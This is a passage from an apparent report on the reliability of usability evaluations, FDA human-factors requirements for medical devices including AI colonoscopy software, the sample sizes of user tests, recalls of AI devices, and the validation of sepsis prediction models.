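Usability evaluators usually produce a list of problems instead of a probability. They may watch people use a product or inspect it themselves against general design principles (heuristic evaluation). Different evaluators tend to report different problems, which researchers call the evaluator effect.

*The Evaluator Effect in Usability Tests* (Jacobsen, Hertzum and John, 1998) reports a study in which four evaluators watched the same four videotaped test sessions. Together they found 93 problems, of which only 20 per cent were reported by all four evaluators and 46 per cent by just one. They agreed more about severe problems, but even then only 41 per cent were reported by all four and 22 per cent by just one.

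The usability consultant Rolf Molich ran a series of studies, the Comparative Usability Evaluations (CUE), in which teams independently assessed the same product and then compared their reports. In the first study, in 1998, four teams assessed a desktop calendar. Sauro's *How Large Is the Evaluator Effect in Usability Testing?* counts 162 reported problems, only one of which was found by all four teams.

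Sauro, of the research firm MeasuringU, compares such studies using "any-two agreement". For each pair of evaluators, he divides the number of problems that both found by the number that at least one of them found, then averages over all pairs. Two of the calendar teams found 100 different problems between them and had two in common, so their agreement was 2 per cent. The average over all six pairs was about 4 per cent.

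Any-two agreement makes evaluators seem to disagree more than they do. If two evaluators each list 20 problems and have 10 in common, they share half of each list, but their any-two agreement is 33 per cent, because they listed 30 different problems between them and share 10.

Sauro collected 33 results on agreement between evaluators, which ranged from 4 to 75 per cent with a median of 27. MeasuringU's *The Value of Multiple Evaluators in Heuristic Evaluations* cites a similar range, 5 to 65 per cent, from work by Hertzum and Jacobsen. Sauro's median combines studies in which the evaluators watched the same participants with studies in which they often had different users, tasks or methods. MeasuringU's *Is What You See What You Get?* reports average agreement of about 17 per cent when few of these factors are controlled, which is also the median of the 23 uncontrolled results in Sauro's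 table. For evaluators who watched the same participants, Sauro gives a median of 59 per cent, although the ten results marked as controlled in his table have a median of about 50. If two evaluators' lists are equally long, 17 per cent agreement means that they share about three items in ten, and 50 per cent means two in three.

Experienced professionals also find different problems from one another. In the fourth CUE study, 17 professional teams assessed a New York hotel's booking system. Eight teams inspected it and nine tested it with users (Lauesen and Musgrove, 2005, *Heuristic Evaluation of User Interfaces versus Usability Testing*). Sauro's table gives any-two agreement of 10.5 per cent among the inspecting teams and 17 per cent among those testing with users. In the ninth CUE study, 35 professionals analysed the same five videos of people using a car-rental website. Molich reports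 that they found more than 200 problems, only a few of which were reported by more than half of the participants.

Hertzum, Molich and Jacobsen (2014), in *What you get is what you see*, also tested experienced professionals. Nine of them analysed recordings of moderated sessions, and on average each reported 33 per cent of the problems the group found. If their lists had not overlapped, the average would have been 11 per cent.

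### Why the lists differ

Evaluators who choose their own tasks will see different parts of a product. Suppose two teams assess the chemical plant's pump alert from the first section. One asks operators to respond to a single alert, and the other asks them to hand over a shift while three alerts are open. Only the second team can discover that the incoming operator doesn't know which alerts her colleague has already rejected. The supplier may have caused this difference by asking both teams whether the alert is "easy to use" without specifying which situations matter.

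When the teams share recordings, the choice of tasks can no longer explain their disagreement, but they can still disagree about what counts as a problem. Suppose an operator hesitates for six seconds and then correctly accepts an alert. One evaluator records a problem because the operator was unsure what the confidence figure meant, while another records none because the operator was careful and succeeded. Neither evaluator is wrong unless the supplier has defined a problem in advance, for example as any delay of more than five seconds.

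Assessors must also judge how severe each problem is, which depends on what might happen next. A six-second delay is trivial if the pump will run for another hour but serious if the vessel is already overheating. Molich reports that participants in the ninth CUE study often rated severity very differently. In a safety assessment, such disagreement can matter more than a missed problem, because a team that labels a dangerous fault "minor" may leave it uncorrected.

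Some of the measured disagreement may come from how researchers compare the evaluators' lists. If one evaluator writes that operators overlook the confidence figure and another writes that the figure is too pale, the researchers have to decide whether these are the same problem. Sauro found only one study in which the researchers defined how they made this decision, so differences of a few percentage points between studies mean little.

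### When disagreement is not an error

Two evaluators can have low agreement even when all their findings are correct. Suppose a product has 100 real problems and each evaluator finds 30 of them at random. They will have about nine in common out of the 51 that at least one of them found, so their agreement is about 18 per cent, which is close to the typical figure for uncontrolled studies. But the same figure could arise if the evaluators agreed on a few real problems and imagined the rest, so someone has to check whether the reported problems make other users fail to know which explanation is right.

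Sauro argues that agreement may not even be the goal, because usability testing is meant to improve the product and evaluators with different perspectives catch more problems. This is a good argument for formative tests, because a designer who receives two different lists of real faults can fix the faults on both.

Differences between evaluators' findings are more worrying in a summative test, where the customer wants to know whether anything dangerous remains. Competent evaluators regularly miss problems that others find, so one evaluator's report of no serious faults is weak evidence that there are none. A report of a serious fault deserves attention even if only one evaluator noticed it.

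Fixed tasks and written pass criteria should make summative tests more repeatable than open-ended searches for problems. Two scorers will rarely disagree about whether a crew finished within 40 minutes, but their agreement doesn't show that 40 minutes is the right limit. In the American experiment, three of the four crews failed to isolate the ruptured steam generator within that time. With a longer limit, some of those crews might have passed with the same performance.

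### One reviewer or several

Additional reviewers are most useful for finding problems that the first one missed. If each reviewer has a one-in-three chance of finding each problem, roughly the rate in the 2014 study, three reviewers working separately should find about 70 per cent of the problems and five should find about 87 per cent (1 − (2/3)³ and 1 − (2/3)⁵). The real figures are probably lower, because some problems are much harder to see than others and the one-in-three rate counts only problems that somebody in the group found.

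Relying on one excellent reviewer instead of several is not dependable, since MeasuringU notes that a strong evaluator will not find many problems in every interface. It is also better for reviewers to write their lists of problems before they confer. If they watch the sessions together, the first person to speak may draw everyone's attention to the same fault, and the customer cannot see how much the reviewers would have disagreed.

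Adding reviewers does little to correct errors they share. At Halden, many teams underestimated the difficulty of the hardest actions, so an average of their predictions could still have been too low. More teams would have made the average more stable, but not necessarily closer to the crews' actual performance. For a task that could cause serious harm, money for a fourth team of analysts may be better spent on testing more crews in the simulator.

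A supplier using a language model as a reviewer could run it ten times on the same recordings and get ten similar lists of findings. These would not be ten independent opinions, because every run could miss the same errors. Agreement with one human expert would also be weak evidence, since two experts watching the same sessions may share only two-thirds of their findings. A better test would use recordings in which the dangerous use errors are already known, and count how many the model misses and how many it reports that did not occur.

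## Medical devices: how the FDA reviews manufacturers' user tests

A company that needs permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell a medical device runs a summative test with users or pays a consultancy to run it. FDA staff review the company's report as part of the application, but they don't repeat the test with other users. The agency therefore relies on one team's findings, even though competent teams often find different problems.

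FDA reviewers see much of the evidence from a manufacturer's user tests but not the test sessions. In *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions* (2022), a draft of its current guidance, the agency asked for the full test protocol, sample scripts and an analysis of every use error that could have caused harm. It noted that a submission does not typically include all the raw data. A reviewer may therefore be unable to tell if a moderator hinted at the answer. An FDA investigator can generally ask to see the records that the manufacturer has to keep.

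The FDA can have more influence before the test. It encourages manufacturers to submit a draft protocol, much as nuclear applicants can send the NRC their test plan. Financial independence is weak because the manufacturer pays for the test, even when a consultancy runs it.

The FDA has two main guidance documents on human factors. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016) explains how manufacturers should study users and test the finished design. The FDA revised it in August 2026, but Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026) describes the revision as mainly an update of terms that left the core expectations unchanged. The other document covers what manufacturers should send to the agency, which issued the final version on 29 May 2026 and implemented it on 1 August. Neither document is binding, so a manufacturer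 can take another approach that satisfies the law.

The newer guidance sorts submissions into three categories, which determine how much a manufacturer reports but not how it tests. An agency engineer confirmed at a public event in July that a device in the lowest category is subject to the same standard of validation testing as a similar device in the highest (FDA transcript, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, 2026). The FDA recommends that manufacturers keep their human-factors records whether or not they submit them.

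### Listing what users could do wrong

Before the summative test, the manufacturer prepares a use-related risk analysis, a table of every task users must perform with the device and how each could go wrong. The slides for the July event, *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance* (Fiala and Maiorana, 2026), list the columns the FDA recommends for this table.

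The table below fills in those columns with invented entries for AI software that analyzes the video during a colonoscopy and marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. GI Genius is a real product of this type. FDA's *De Novo Classification Request for GI Genius* describes it as drawing attention to images to help detect lesions.

| User task | Possible use error | Hazardous situation and harm | Severity | Critical task? | Risk control | How to validate it |
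|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm that detection is running | Starts with detection switched off | Doctor wrongly expects help; a growth remains and becomes cancer | Serious | Yes | Status light beside the video | Simulated examination that begins with detection off |
| Examine an area that the software marks | Dismisses a correct marker as a false alarm | Growth remains and becomes cancer | Serious | Yes | Marker stays visible while the area is in view | Video with correct and false markers |
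| Examine an area with no marker | Assumes that it is healthy and looks less carefully | Growth remains and becomes cancer | Serious | Yes | Warning in the instructions; training | Video with growths that the software missed |
| Set the volume of the start-up sound | Sets it too loud | Brief annoyance | Negligible | No | Volume preview | No separate test |

The manufacturer fills in each row from left to right. It starts with a task, predicts a wrong action or a failure to act, and works out what harm might follow. It then rates the severity of that harm on a scale it chooses and has to explain.

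The FDA considers a task critical if getting it wrong could cause serious harm, even if users will almost never get it wrong. This is sensible, because the manufacturer usually has no reliable estimate of how often users will make a mistake. The FDA counts compromised medical care as harm, and its definition of serious injury includes injuries that need medical treatment to prevent permanent damage.

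The last two columns list a remedy for each risk and a test for each remedy. In its 2016 guidance, the FDA ranks designing the hazard out of the device first, protective features such as interlocks and alerts second, and instructions and training last, because they depend on the user's memory. In the third row, the manufacturer has chosen the weakest kind of remedy. A better one isn't obvious, since the software can't mark a growth it failed to detect, but it might be able to measure how quickly the doctor withdraws the camera and warn her to slow down.

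An outside reviewer should check that the manufacturer has included the third row, which may matter more than the others for AI that advises a person. The manufacturer might leave it out on the grounds that an unmarked growth is the algorithm's failure, since the FDA's 2022 draft excludes results caused solely by a device failure from its definition of use error. But the doctor is supposed to examine unmarked tissue too. If she fails to see the growth clearly because she has stopped looking carefully, the software's failure is not the sole cause.

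The FDA expects the manufacturer to update the table as it discovers new hazards. For example, if trainees in a formative test mistake the marker for part of the camera's own display, the manufacturer should add that error and decide how to prevent it.

### Deciding what to submit

A flowchart with four decision points leads the manufacturer to one of the three categories. Each category includes the information required for the one below it:

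| Category | When it applies | What the manufacturer submits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A modified device with no change to its interface, users, uses, environment, training or labelling | A conclusion and a high-level summary |
| 2 | No critical tasks are new or affected, or some are but the manufacturer can justify leaving out new test data | Also the rationale, descriptions of the users and the interface, and known use problems |
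| 3 | Critical tasks are new or affected, and the circumstances call for test data | Also the earlier evaluations, the use-related risk analysis and the summative test |

At Decision Point A, the manufacturer says whether the device is a modification of one that the FDA has already authorised. The manufacturer can also answer yes for a new device if the interface is similar to that of another of its products and it wants to reuse that product's human-factors evidence. Decision Point B applies only to modifications. If the manufacturer has made none of the changes listed in the first row of the table, the device goes into Category 1.

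New devices skip B and go to Decision Point C, where the question is whether the risk analysis contains any critical tasks. For modified devices, the question at C is whether the change adds a critical task or affects an existing one. Often it does neither. Fiala and Maiorana give the example of an implanted drug pump with a larger reservoir. The labelling changes, but the drug's concentration and the doctor's dose calculation do not, so the pump belongs in Category 2.

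Under the 2022 draft, a yes at Decision Point C led straight to Category 3. The final guidance adds Decision Point D, where the manufacturer decides whether it should submit summative test data by considering how safely people have used similar interfaces, how complex the interface is and whether the existing risk controls are adequate. A new blood lancet, for example, involves critical tasks but can go into Category 2, because it is simple and similar lancets have been on sale for years. A drug pump that replaces its monochrome screen with a colour touchscreen goes into Category 3, because doctors will set doses in a new way on a type of device with a history of use errors.

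*Decision Point D and Other Changes That Will Affect Your Next FDA Submission* (Healthcare Human Factors, 2026), published by a consultancy that helps manufacturers with such submissions, lists other circumstances that the FDA treats as reasons for testing. They include novel technology, a new use or environment, more severe potential harm, and recent recalls or complaints that investigators have traced to use error. When a modification affects critical tasks but the old risk controls still work, a manufacturer can give a rationale instead of new test results. The FDA wants that rationale to include objective evidence that the controls remain effective, according to *FDA provides additional examples, clarity in human factors guidance* (Al-Faruque, 2026).

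At the July event, the FDA said the considerations at D have no fixed order of importance. It also declined to define a complex interface, partly because features such as AI and adaptive algorithms keep changing what "complex" means. Lenz (2026), in *FDA Issues Final Guidance for Content of Human Factors Information*, expects manufacturers and the agency to disagree about some cases, such as a device that has a complicated interface but also a long record of safe use in similar products.

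Decision Point D should save manufacturers from reporting expensive tests of simple and familiar devices. But a device may seem to have a history of safe use only because nobody reported its problems. If doctors blame themselves for missing a growth, they may never complain about the software, and another manufacturer can then cite the lack of complaints as evidence that its similar interface is safe.

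The agency has some protection against this, because reviewers can reject the rationale and ask for the test results. In Lenz's experience, reviewers expect to see such studies, and she advises companies to have the results ready even when they think the guidance allows them to submit without them. She also suggests that more devices may need a study, because the FDA now asks every manufacturer to choose a category on its electronic application form and support the choice.

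### One AI device, three submissions

Suppose a company that has never sold a medical device applies to market the colonoscopy software. It answers no at A and goes straight to C, where its risk analysis contains three critical tasks. At D, it should choose Category 3 and submit a full summative test, because the technology is new to the company and the use error in the third row of its table comes from trust in the software. The company could argue that the interface is simple, since the doctor only has to notice a marker, but a simple interface does not prevent that error. Its case for Category 2 would be stronger if several similar products had been on sale for years.

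The next year, the company adds a confidence percentage to each marker. It answers yes at A and B, because this is a modification and the interface has changed. At C, it must decide whether the percentage affects a critical task. The 2022 draft advised manufacturers to consider whether a change influences what users perceive or think. A doctor who sees "35%" may dismiss a marker she would previously have examined. The company would then need good evidence at D to avoid submitting a new test.

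Finally, the company improves the algorithm but does not change the screen. The FDA's guidance gives almost exactly this example and puts the device in Category 1. Fiala and Maiorana show a sample submission of two short paragraphs, in which the manufacturer states that the interface, labelling, training, users and uses are unchanged, that the device needs no further risk controls, and that it is therefore supplying no new user-test data.

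This example is too generous if the improvement changes how doctors behave. Suppose patients have 1,000 growths and the old software marks 900. Doctors confirm all 900 and find 70 of the 100 it missed, for a total of 970. The new software marks 950, but doctors have come to trust it and now find only 15 of the remaining 50, for a total of 965. The algorithm has improved, but the patients are slightly worse off. These figures are invented, and in practice the improvement could easily outweigh the loss of vigilance. But the manufacturer can't tell which has happened by confirming that the interface is the same.

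The FDA may still detect the problem in another part of the application, since it assesses more than human factors. A clinical study in which doctors use the new software would measure how many growths the doctors and the software find together, whereas a study of the algorithm alone would not. The example also assumes that the labelling stays the same. If the company updates a detection rate printed in its instructions, it has to answer yes at B and consider at C whether the change affects a critical task.

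### How the summative test works

In its 2016 guidance, the FDA asks manufacturers to test every critical task with participants who represent the real users, on a finished interface and in conditions close to actual use. For the colonoscopy software, the company might show doctors recorded examinations in a dim room while a nurse asks questions and a monitor sounds an alarm. The company should define success for each task in advance, such as stopping to examine every growth in the video, whether or not the software marks it.

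The moderator should let participants work as naturally as possible. Moderators often ask participants to think aloud in formative tests, but the FDA doesn't accept this in a summative test, because users wouldn't do it at work. Participants can have the instructions if real users would, but the moderator shouldn't tell participants to read them. The company should measure time only when speed matters clinically, as it does with a defibrillator.

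Participants' training should match what customers will receive. The FDA also wants a gap between training and testing, because people forget some of what they learn. An hour is enough for some devices, while others need a day or more. These gaps are too short for the test to capture automation bias that develops over months of use.

The manufacturer's employees shouldn't be participants in the user tests, except in rare cases where all the users are employees, such as specialised repair staff. The FDA also generally wants participants who live in the United States, because clinical practice and units of measurement differ elsewhere.

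After the scenarios, the moderator interviews participants about what went wrong and what nearly did. For critical tasks, observation takes priority over interviews because participants may not know that they made a mistake. In the colonoscopy test, a doctor who overlooked an unmarked growth would not know to report it, so the company has to know where the growths are and record where she looked.

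The FDA says that passing results should show no use errors that could cause serious harm and could be eliminated or reduced by a better interface. A device can therefore pass even after a participant makes a dangerous error, if the manufacturer shows that no feasible change would reduce the risk further. If the manufacturer tries to fix the error with a clearer warning or more training, it has to supply new data showing that the fix works.

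### Why 15 participants

The 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 participants from each distinct group of users. Groups are distinct if they do different tasks or have characteristics likely to affect how they use the device. Specialists and trainees might count as two groups for the colonoscopy software, in which case the recommended minimum would be 30 participants.

The figure of 15 participants predates the guidance. Citeline's *Human Factors* refers to a May 2009 trade-press report that the FDA expected at least that many. A guest column in Outsourced Pharma (2019) traces the figure to a 2003 study by Faulkner, who collected data from 60 people with varied experience of computers and of the software she was testing. Borsci, Macredie and colleagues describe the resulting expectation that 15 people per major group should reveal 90 to 97 per cent of usability problems, and they argue for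 a more nuanced way of choosing the sample size.

That percentage is less reassuring than it sounds, because common problems are the easiest to find. If a quarter of users have trouble with a menu, a test with 15 people will almost certainly reveal it (1 − 0.75¹⁵ ≈ 99 per cent). But a problem that affects one user in 100 had a 55 per cent chance of affecting none of Faulkner's 60 participants (0.99⁶⁰), in which case the study could not have counted it.

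The manufacturer needs to know how often a test with 15 people would miss a dangerous error. If 5 per cent of users make the error, the probability that none of the 15 makes it is 0.95¹⁵, so the test would miss it about 46 per cent of the time.

The same calculation gives the number of error-free participants needed to rule out a given error rate with 95 per cent confidence:

| True share of users who make the error | Chance that at least one of 15 makes it | Error-free participants needed to show that the rate is lower |
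|---|---|---|
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 20% | 96% | 14 |

With 15 participants and no errors, the upper limit is about 18 per cent, as in the first section's example. To show that fewer than 1 per cent of users make the error, the manufacturer needs 299 people who all avoid it, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. These figures assume the participants are a random sample of the real users and don't influence one another. If the volunteers are unusually careful, the true uncertainty is larger.

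Testing more tasks doesn't solve this. If 15 doctors each complete 20 critical tasks without an error, the manufacturer has 300 successes, but only 15 for any one task. It would need to test many more doctors to show that fewer than 1 per cent overlook an unmarked growth, and specialists are expensive to recruit.

Defenders of the usual sample size reply that the test is meant to find the causes of errors, not to estimate how often they occur. Slides from the National Academies' Board on Human-Systems Integration describe summative tests as qualitative, with testers asking about failures, close calls and possible problems even when the participants succeed. On this view, if one doctor of 15 misreads the status light, the manufacturer should find out why and fix the light, whether the true error rate is 2 per cent or 20.

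The reply has some merit, because people often have difficulty with a task without failing it. Suppose 5 per cent of doctors misread the light and another 15 per cent hesitate or correct themselves. The chance that at least one of 15 participants will show some sign of the problem is then 96 per cent, while the chance that at least one will misread the light is 54 per cent. A good moderator could find the cause even if no participant misreads the light.

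The reply is less convincing for errors that give no warning. A doctor who trusts the software too much doesn't hesitate over unmarked tissue, and she may sincerely say in the interview that she always checks it. The reply also doesn't explain how the manufacturer can conclude from a clean result that people will use the device safely. According to the FDA, the test is meant to demonstrate that intended users can operate the device without serious use errors, and the agency wants results that apply to actual use. A successful test with 15 people shows that they revealed no serious problem that the manufacturer could reasonably fix. Evidence that dangerous errors are rare has to come mostly from larger studies or use after sale, including recalls and outcome trials.

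A manufacturer could reasonably combine the approaches by testing most critical tasks with 15 people and using a larger sample for the one or two where a mistake could most easily kill someone. For the colonoscopy software, doctors could review recorded examinations remotely, which would make a sample of 59 or more affordable. The test would be less realistic, but the company could learn far more about whether doctors still notice what the software misses.

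### AI advice that the FDA does not review

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software. The agency proposed that manufacturers describe the intended users and their training, how the software fits into clinical work, and how much it automates compared with existing practice. It also recommended evaluating whether users can find and understand the information they need. The draft covers only software that legally counts as a medical device, which excludes some clinical AI.

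US law excludes certain software that supports clinicians' decisions from the definition of a device. If a product meets all the criteria for this exclusion, its maker doesn't have to submit a device application, and the FDA doesn't review any user tests. The agency explains how it currently interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026).

One criterion is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA discussed automation bias under a different criterion, which concerns the kind of recommendation the software gives. The 2026 version moved the reference to the independent-review criterion, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

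The law firm calls the reference controversial, because doctors routinely make urgent decisions and the FDA's only citation for its concern is a 2004 aeronautics article. That citation is weak support for a rule about medicine. But doctors' experience with urgent decisions doesn't show that they are immune to automation bias, and the new position is arguably better, because software can display its reasons without anyone reading them. If a program recommends an antibiotic and lists the laboratory results behind its choice, a busy doctor could review them, but the manufacturer would need a user test to find out whether she does.

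The 2026 guidance also relaxes the FDA's approach to some products. In *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software*, Danzis and Dworkin (2026) consider the most consequential change to be how the FDA treats software that gives a single recommendation instead of several options. In 2022, the agency had also said that software giving a patient's risk score for a specific disease could not qualify for the exclusion. The new version deletes that statement and lists several risk-score functions over which the FDA would exercise enforcement discretion, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) explains. The agency would choose not to enforce the device requirements for these functions, but could decide to enforce them later.

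This reduces the burden on developers of low-risk tools. It also means that two programs could create similar opportunities for overreliance while only one goes through the flowchart. A hospital that buys the other program may have to ask the developer for its user tests or run its own tests.

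## Medical AI in use: recalls, outcome trials and sepsis alerts

Once a device is on the market, researchers can study what happens to patients, why manufacturers recall it and how clinicians respond to it. This evidence is especially important for medical AI because most devices reach the American market through the 510(k) route. The manufacturer has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which usually doesn't require a new clinical trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) found that 877 of 903 AI devices had taken this route.

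### Few trials measure patients' outcomes

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for clinical evidence on every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They collected trial registration numbers from the FDA's summary pages, extracted details from the trial registry, and searched the medical research database PubMed for publications.

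They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5 per cent) to registered prospective trials, although their table classifies four of these trials as retrospective. Twelve devices had results in the registry and 12 had a peer-reviewed publication. Only three had a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Most of the other trials measured diagnostic accuracy. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and only nine trials had more than 500 participants.

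Trials that measure patient outcomes are particularly relevant to human factors because they test the users along with the software, whereas a study of accuracy may involve no users. A correct warning helps a patient only if someone notices it, believes it and acts in time.

The paper's title overstates what the search could establish. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed unregistered trials and manufacturers' unpublished studies. They also counted a trial as patient-centred only if its primary endpoint was patient-centred, which excluded trials that recorded deaths only as a secondary measure. Only the PubMed search could have found a trial that a hospital registered after the FDA wrote its summary page. The study also had no comparison group of conventional devices, so it cannot show that AI devices have less evidence behind them.

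Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reached a similar result by a different method in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*. They read the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices and found patient outcomes reported for three. Windecker and colleagues found some kind of clinical performance study for 505 of their 903 devices, but about half of those studies did not state their design, and only 12 were randomised.

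### What recalls can reveal

A recall can mean removing a device from use or correcting it, for example with a software update. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices a total of 182 times. About 43 per cent of these recalls happened within a year of clearance, roughly double the proportion for all 510(k) devices.

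Lee and colleagues found that, after adjusting for company type, year of clearance and medical specialty, devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). They suggest that the 510(k) process may overlook early failures.

However, they did not adjust for whether the AI was part of a physical machine. Many "AI devices" are scanners or other equipment that contain some AI software. Lin and colleagues list recalls for a faulty locking mechanism, lubricating grease that could spoil images of the head, and noise loud enough to damage patients' hearing. If scanners often get clearance without a clinical study and break down in more ways than software does, devices without studies will have more recalls even if studies would have prevented none of them.

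Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, did take hardware into account. They followed the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues and found that manufacturers had recalled 43 by August 2024. The recall rate was 12.1 per cent for devices that combined software with hardware and 2.1 per cent for software alone.

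The table below shows the effect of the adjustment. The last column gives the estimated chance of recall within a year, with 95 per cent credible intervals, for a typical radiology device with hardware and no reported safety problems.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Estimated one-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 (2.6%) | 3.7% (1.2 to 12.7) |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 (7.8%) | 4.9% (1.6 to 16.8) |
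| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) | 5.4% (1.6 to 19.2) |

In the raw figures, devices without a clinical study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. After adjustment, the estimated risk is only about a third higher, and the intervals overlap almost completely. Ren and colleagues conclude that missing information about clinical studies raises the hazard of recall, but they count an effect as real if its probability is at least 80 per cent, which is a lenient threshold. The link between missing studies and recalls is plausible, but weaker than the odds ratio from Lee and colleagues suggests.

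### What recalls miss about users

Ren and colleagues also found that 31 devices had reports of problems with how people used them, and manufacturers had recalled 12 of these. Manufacturers had recalled under 4 per cent of the other 872 devices. Only seven devices had reports of problems with the interface between person and device, but manufacturers had recalled four of them.

They conclude from this that use-related problems most often triggered recalls. Their data do not establish this, because the data show only whether anyone had reported a usage problem with a device, not why the manufacturer recalled it. Usage problems were reported for 12 recalled devices and software problems for 11. Some of the reports were also manufacturers' own safety notices about corrective action, which may simply announce the recall.

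Recall categories can also hide use errors. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of their 182 recall events to diagnostic or measurement errors and have no category for use errors. Lin and colleagues describe a recall of software that could show a different patient's images when a user compared scans. They correctly class it as a software fault, but whether it harmed anyone would depend on whether the radiologist noticed the wrong name. Only 30 of the 691 decision summaries they read listed user errors as a risk.

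Overreliance is even less likely to appear in these records. If the colonoscopy software from the previous section fails to mark a growth and the doctor misses it too, nothing has visibly malfunctioned. The patient may be diagnosed with cancer years later, and nobody may connect it with the software. A low recall rate is therefore poor evidence that clinicians are supervising a device well. To assess their supervision, researchers need to know which patients were ill, what the software showed the clinicians and what the clinicians did. Studies of sepsis alerts have come closer than most to collecting all of this information.

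### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the early signs are easily mistaken for those of other illnesses. Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records to many American hospitals, released a model in 2018 that uses patients' records to score their risk of sepsis. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

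Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They measured its area under the curve (AUC), the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would achieve 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic's model achieved 0.63, substantially worse than the company had reported.

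Abulibdeh and colleagues note that, at the alert threshold used in the study, the model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis while generating alerts for 18 per cent of all patients. Sepsis occurred in about 7 per cent of stays, so about 70 patients in 1,000 stays would develop it. The model would flag 23 of them, along with more than 150 patients who did not have sepsis. A nurse who investigated every alert would find sepsis in about one of every eight and would still have to catch most cases without the model.

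Epic disputed the study, as Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be clinically meaningful. The disagreement shows the value of technical independence. A reviewer who accepted Epic's definition could have repeated the analysis on new patients and confirmed Epic's figure, but hospitals would have learned little from it about whether the alert would help.

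An accurate score may also be of little use if it comes too late. Wong and colleagues later noted that the original version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor. If a doctor orders antibiotics because she suspects an infection, the order raises the score, and she then gets an alert about something she already suspects. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary on clinical AI, cites an evaluation in which the model's accuracy fell from 87 to 63 per cent when researchers used only data from before clinicians suspected sepsis, and to 53 per cent when they used only data from before anyone ordered a blood culture.

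The commentary also reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13 per cent of the model's alerts in 2023. This could be a sign of alert fatigue, but ignoring the alerts may have been reasonable if most were false or late. The figure alone doesn't show whether the alerts staff ignored were false or late.

### The second version at four health systems

Epic released a new version in 2022. Each hospital can tune it to its own past patients, and Epic reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare the sites fairly, they set each one's alert threshold so that the model caught 60 per cent of the sepsis cases they analysed:

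| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over clinicians, when correct | 7.1 hours | 3.4 hours | 1.4 hours | 3.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the analysis | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

This time the independent figures are broadly in line with the vendor's. The new version did better than the original at every site. At the same sensitivity, only 7 to 14 per cent of the patients flagged by the original developed sepsis.

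Even so, between 74 and 87 per cent of flagged patients did not develop sepsis, depending on the site. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but its alerts were not the most reliable because sepsis was rarest there, which raises the share of false alarms. The thresholds also varied widely. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37 instead of finding its own, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its cases, perhaps far fewer. Wong and colleagues advise every hospital to validate the model locally and note that health systems commonly install such tools without doing so.

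The last row of the table matters to anyone who relies on the alert. Epic recommends ignoring scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model detects 60 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, it detects only about 42 per cent of all sepsis cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably so ill on arrival that staff needed no alert, but a nurse who has heard that the model detects 60 per cent of cases would still overestimate how much protection it gives.

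The results may also be slightly biased in favour of the new version, because clinicians could see its alerts while the original ran silently. The study counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had taken a culture and given antibiotics, among other criteria. An alert could prompt a doctor to do both, which would make the patient more likely to be counted as septic and the alert more likely to be counted as correct. The effect was probably modest, since the hospitals' sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels.

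By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations were still using the original, four years after the first study by Wong and colleagues.

### TREWS and the clinicians who responded

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, prompts clinicians to confirm or dismiss its sepsis alerts, which gave researchers a record of how clinicians responded. In 2022, Roy Adams and colleagues published a study of five hospitals where TREWS had monitored 590,736 patients. They focused on 6,877 patients with sepsis whose alert came before any antibiotics.

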